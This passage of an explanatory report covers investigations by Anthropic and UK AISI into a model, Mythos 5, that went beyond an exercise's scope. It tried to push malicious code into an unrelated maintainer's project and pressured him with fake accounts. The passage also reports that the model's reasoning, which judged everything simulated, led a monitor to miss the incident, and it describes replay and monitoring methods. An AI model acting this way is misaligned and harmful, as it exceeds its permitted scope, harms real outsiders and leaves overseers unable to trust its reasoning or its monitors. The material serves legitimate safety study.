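The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the agent's reasoning led it to judge that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%, so for this run it worked better without the agent's own account.

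Removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case. The monitor would have flagged the research model's run, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor did not flag the tool calls and results alone. A monitor that checked each run both with and without the reasoning could catch both kinds of case, and a large difference between the two verdicts would be worth investigating.

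Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors, which stop a model from leaving its test environment, reliably catch this behavior. Unlike an auditor, a live monitor can prevent the harm without working out why the model was about to cause it.

### The UK AI Security Institute replays its own incident

Mythos 5 was involved in another incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. This time the internet access was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into the project of a software maintainer unconnected to the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure that person.

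UK AISI was more careful in August than Anthropic had been in July. It wrote that it couldn't yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and that its analysis presented "a mixed picture". It published its full inquiry on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a technical report.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compacted the transcript into a summary at a point just before the model submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, stating in various ways that the maintainer was a real outsider. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model imitating the tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

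With only about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when left to continue, it went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Here, "attacking" includes preparing an attack.

The researchers questioned different copies of the model from the ones that attacked, so no single run contains both the admission and the attack. The attacking copies may never have considered the question the researchers asked. Across the models that attacked, only 11–57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may work better when the model is answering a direct question than when it is busy with a long task, but they could not check this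 because they had no access to the training.

The results again depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite saying that the attack would harm real people, but only three showed a clear mismatch between answer and action when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. An overseer should therefore not treat a model's correct answer about an action as a sign that it would refrain from it.

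The results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, because a single unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's work, while 16 clarifications failed to stop it in UK AISI's. The reason may be where the information appeared. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, before the model had done any harm. UK AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still contained a ranked plan for continuing an attack already under way. Placement could explain much of the gap, since the scope reminder in Anthropic's test quickly stopped working, but the tasks also differed and nobody has tested this explanation.

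Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid justifications that models gave for saying the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that made the attack acceptable, which is hard to explain as ordinary error.

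Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. Another model reviewed the new tool results in 25 of these runs. It found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in 1. Anthropic had seen the same trend in the other incident.

### Whether newer models behave better

Both organizations found that newer Claude models did less harm than Mythos 5 in simulated versions of these tasks. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized that they were being tested.

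UK AISI's doubt has some support. In its larger evaluation of 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presented a different difficulty because it attempted delivery in 32% of runs but correctly stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated.

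The rates also vary greatly with the setup. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke them, so these figures can't be compared directly with UK AISI's. Mythos 5 had a higher rate than its successors in both sets of results, but neither set predicts behavior in ordinary use.

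It also matters why a model didn't attack. When Mythos 5 didn't attack in UK AISI's evaluation, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to open an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Counting attacks doesn't distinguish these cases, but a model stopped by obstacles may well attack once they are gone.

### What a provenance graph would have added

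Neither organization reports using a provenance graph, though one would have made some of their questions easier to answer, including which runs contained incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. If each tool result had carried a label showing whether it came from inside the exercise or from the open internet, a simple query might have found all the incidents. The label would have had to come from the network, because the exercise was wrongly documented as having no internet access.

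For Opus 4.7, an auditor could have searched the graph for an instruction that supported attacking the real company and would have found none. The only support was a similar name and the model's ability to reach the system. This search would have established the lack of permission without questioning the model, though only resampling could show that a notice about permission would change its behavior.

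The graph would have been most useful for tracing the claim that the environment was simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the UK AISI transcript, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and parts of the real environment. A graph could trace those labels back to the agent's earlier statements and mark them as declared, like "outdated" in the coding run.

The researchers replaced these labels with neutral wording in all their replays, and Mythos 5 attacked anyway, so the labels weren't necessary for the attack. They may still have made it more likely in the original run, but the replays didn't measure this.

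Information about provenance helped the people who investigated the run far more than it restrained the model. One of the 16 clarifications was that the agent had found the maintainers through its own searches and that the task never mentioned them. Mythos 5 attacked even with that statement in its context.

### Belief, training and outside review

No method settled what Mythos 5 believed, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The model might have held a firm view on poor grounds, or registered doubts that it left out of its reasoning. It might also have had no settled view and written whatever made the next step acceptable. The resampling results are compatible with all three possibilities, and the activation evidence is too weak to distinguish between them. Someone deciding whether to give the model access to real systems may only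 need to know that it often continued after writing that its target might be real.

The cause of the bias is also uncertain. To study the role of training, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained one copy on extra tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more biased reasoning, the median was 6 for the midway version, 2 for the copy given the extra tasks and 4 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had dropped early versions of such tasks from the finished model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake.

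The comparison covered 12 simulated scenarios and is good evidence that training affects the tendency, but it doesn't show where the tendency came from. Many of the model's training tasks take place in simulations, so training may also have taught it to assume it is in a simulation when in doubt. Anthropic found Mythos 5 excusing reckless or dishonest actions in this way in about 0.025% of training episodes, and the rate fell as training went on, so Anthropic could not name a single root cause.

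Anthropic and UK AISI reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5, but the two teams worked closely together and discussed their findings, so this is weaker confirmation than it appears. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, is better placed to provide an outside check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks and gives it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, as well as access to employees, who may share confidential information. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is not part of that investigation and relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report.
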